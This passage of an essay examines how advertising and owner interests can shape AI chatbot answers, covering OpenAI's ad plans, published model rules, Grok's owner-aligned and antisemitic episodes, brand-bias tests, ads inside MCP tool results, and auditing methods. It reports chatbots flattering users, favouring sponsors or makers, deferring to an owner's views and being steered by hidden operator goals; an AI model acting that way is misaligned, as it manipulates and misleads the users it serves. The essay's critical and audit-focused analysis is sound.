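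It also ran a Super Bowl campaign in which chatbots interrupt personal advice to sell something, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", PPC Land reports, and said that OpenAI's main advertising principle forbids exactly what they showed. He was right that they didn't depict OpenAI's format, but their appeal didn't depend on it, and Altman himself had expressed a similar worry in 2024. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* quotes him calling advertising combined with AI "uniquely unsettling", because he wouldn't like having to work out who had paid to influence an answer.

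Anthropic's argument about return visits is good, but it applies to subscriptions as well as advertising. A subscriber who stops opening an assistant will probably cancel, so a company funded by subscriptions also gains from habitual use. It gains less from each additional visit, since the tenth conversation of the day brings in no extra fee and costs money to run. Anthropic could also start showing advertisements. Forrester expects this in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, because companies often attract users with an ad-free product and add advertisements later.

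### What the written rules forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, tell the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, or emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. By late 2025, the document also barred the model from adopting extra goals, including revenue for OpenAI. This goes further than the advertising promise because it would forbid ChatGPT from pushing an expensive subscription even if no advertiser were involved.

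Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. Its rough test is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing her. The feed that shows alarming headlines at midnight would do badly on this test. The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people come back because the friend does them good. Claude is also supposed not to give Anthropic's interests special weight in its advice.

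Both documents allow businesses that build on the models to restrict and direct them. The pharmacy chain could probably have its assistant discuss only its own products, but Anthropic's rules would not let it turn the assistant against the customer's basic interests. Many practices fall between these two, including suggesting the own-brand painkiller first.

The rules describe what the companies want, but training can produce something else. OpenAI's rules already opposed flattery when the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. *Just Ask for a Table* re-examines experiments that Wu and colleagues ran on 23 models. In those experiments, most models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a soft hint from the operator.

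### Grok and its owner

The best-known cases of an owner's views or interests influencing an assistant's answers involve Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes and runs on his platform X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking.

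On May 14, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. Musk had often made similar claims. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early that morning, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. The episode shows that a single edit can alter what an assistant tells people all over X, but not that Musk ordered this one. xAI then published Grok's instructions and promised a stricter review of edits.

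In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to keep the reply engaging. According to the company, these instructions led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its other values. No one seems to have wanted this result, so it crudely resembles the sub-goals that designers never specified, though here the objective was written in plain English.

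The same week, xAI released Grok 4. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it first searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. The instructions he could obtain from it did not tell it to do this. xAI later said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's model, it should find out what the company or Musk thought and agree with that. xAI then told it to form its own conclusions.

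In the February and May episodes, a person wrote the owner's apparent interest into the instructions. In the Grok 4 episode, according to xAI, the model inferred whose side to take without being instructed to, so deleting an instruction would not have fixed the problem.

### Favouring the maker's own products

A chatbot could also serve its maker's interests less openly, by recommending the maker's products. Kran and colleagues (2025) tested for this with DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts that check chatbots for manipulative design. Its six categories include brand bias and user retention, which means attempts to keep people attached to the chatbot. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google and concluded that some favoured their developers' products. All of these models have since been replaced, so the results are weak evidence about any assistant on sale now.

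This bias is easier to detect by comparing several chatbots than by examining one. A single chatbot that calls itself the best might be right. But if researchers ask five chatbots from five companies which of the five is best, and four name themselves, at most one of those four can be right. At least three have either favoured their makers or relied on different evidence. A model could pick up this preference by being trained on a lot of its own company's publicity, even if the company didn't ask for it.

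### What a promise of separation leaves open

OpenAI's promise concerns a direct path, in which an advertiser pays and the answer changes. Keeping the chat model from seeing advertisements is a sensible way to block it. But there is a second path of the kind that Everitt and colleagues draw in their diagrams:

answer → user's later visits → advertisements seen → revenue

Advertising can shape ChatGPT's answers without any advertiser influencing them directly, because OpenAI prefers versions of ChatGPT that bring people back.

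The promise not to optimize for time spent only partly limits how many advertisements a user sees. Suppose a user visits ChatGPT ten times a month for six minutes and sees one advertisement each time. If a new version gets her to visit fifteen times for four minutes, she still spends an hour but sees fifteen advertisements instead of ten. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, an OpenAI post from August 2025, said that the company did pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is partly true, but in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people also return for visits that are barely worth their time.

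OpenAI may never have rewarded a model directly for return visits, but using those visits to decide which version to release could have much the same effect, as with the feeds that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

Because the assistant's answers influence which advertisements are chosen, advertising revenue could also shape the answers. Suppose someone asks how to make her flat quieter. One version of an assistant suggests sealing the gap under the door and moving a bookcase against the wall. Another adds that a thick rug and a white-noise machine would help. Neither version was given any advertisements, but the second conversation attracts bids from rug sellers. A company that kept whichever version earned more per conversation would end up with an assistant that tends to mention things to buy. OpenAI says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, which would count against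 such a choice, but keeping the assistant separate from the advertising system would not prevent it.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, wrote in the *New York Times* that she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's principles. She worried that later ones might not, because a growing advertising business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules.

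OpenAI could also change its ad formats without breaking the promise. It plans to support additional formats and build new ways for businesses to interact with users, a plan that Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, calls a "wide open hole". OpenAI already describes letting people message an advertiser through an ad to ask about a purchase. If a persuasive chatbot answered for the advertiser, users could face something like the assistant that Salvi and colleagues told to sell books, even though ChatGPT's own answers would still be independent.

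Promotion can also reach users from outside OpenAI's advertising system. Assistants increasingly use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined 101,363 connection points for such tools and studied the advertisements that some of them place in their results. The model reads these results before it writes its answer, so the answer can draw on an advertisement that the user may never recognize as one. Promises about ChatGPT also don't bind other companies that put chatbots on their own sites. Third-party chatbot plugins run on more than 10,000 websites, according to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), and the site owners write the chatbots' instructions.

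### What an auditor can check

Auditors with no access to a company's systems can use simulated accounts to check whether advertisements are labeled, where they appear and who gets them. They could also send the same shopping questions from an account with advertisements and one without, and compare how often the answers recommend a company that advertises. They would need about 1,100 answers from each account to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent.

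If both accounts use the same model, that comparison will miss any preference the model learned in training, because the preference will show up in both. She could instead follow companies over time and see whether ChatGPT recommends them more after they start to advertise, compared with similar companies that don't. This might reveal favouritism towards advertisers, but it would miss a general tendency to suggest purchases. To look for that, she would have to compare the model with older versions or with rivals, which differ in many other ways.

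Auditors can also partly detect hidden instructions from outside. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* treats this as a classification problem, in which the auditor sees only what a chatbot writes and has to judge whether its operator has given it a hidden goal. But *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that auditors of personalised systems generally find it hard to build a representative sample of users from outside. It adds that most auditors work from outside because platforms don't cooperate and the law limits what they can do.

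Only someone with internal access can establish what a company rewarded. An auditor would want records showing which signals the company used in training, which measures it used to choose between versions, and whether the team that trains the chat model receives figures on advertising revenue. With those records, she could find out whether the company had rejected a version that users found more helpful in favor of one that brought them back more often. Published instructions are a poor substitute, since Grok 4's were available to anyone but didn't reveal why it looked up Musk's opinions.
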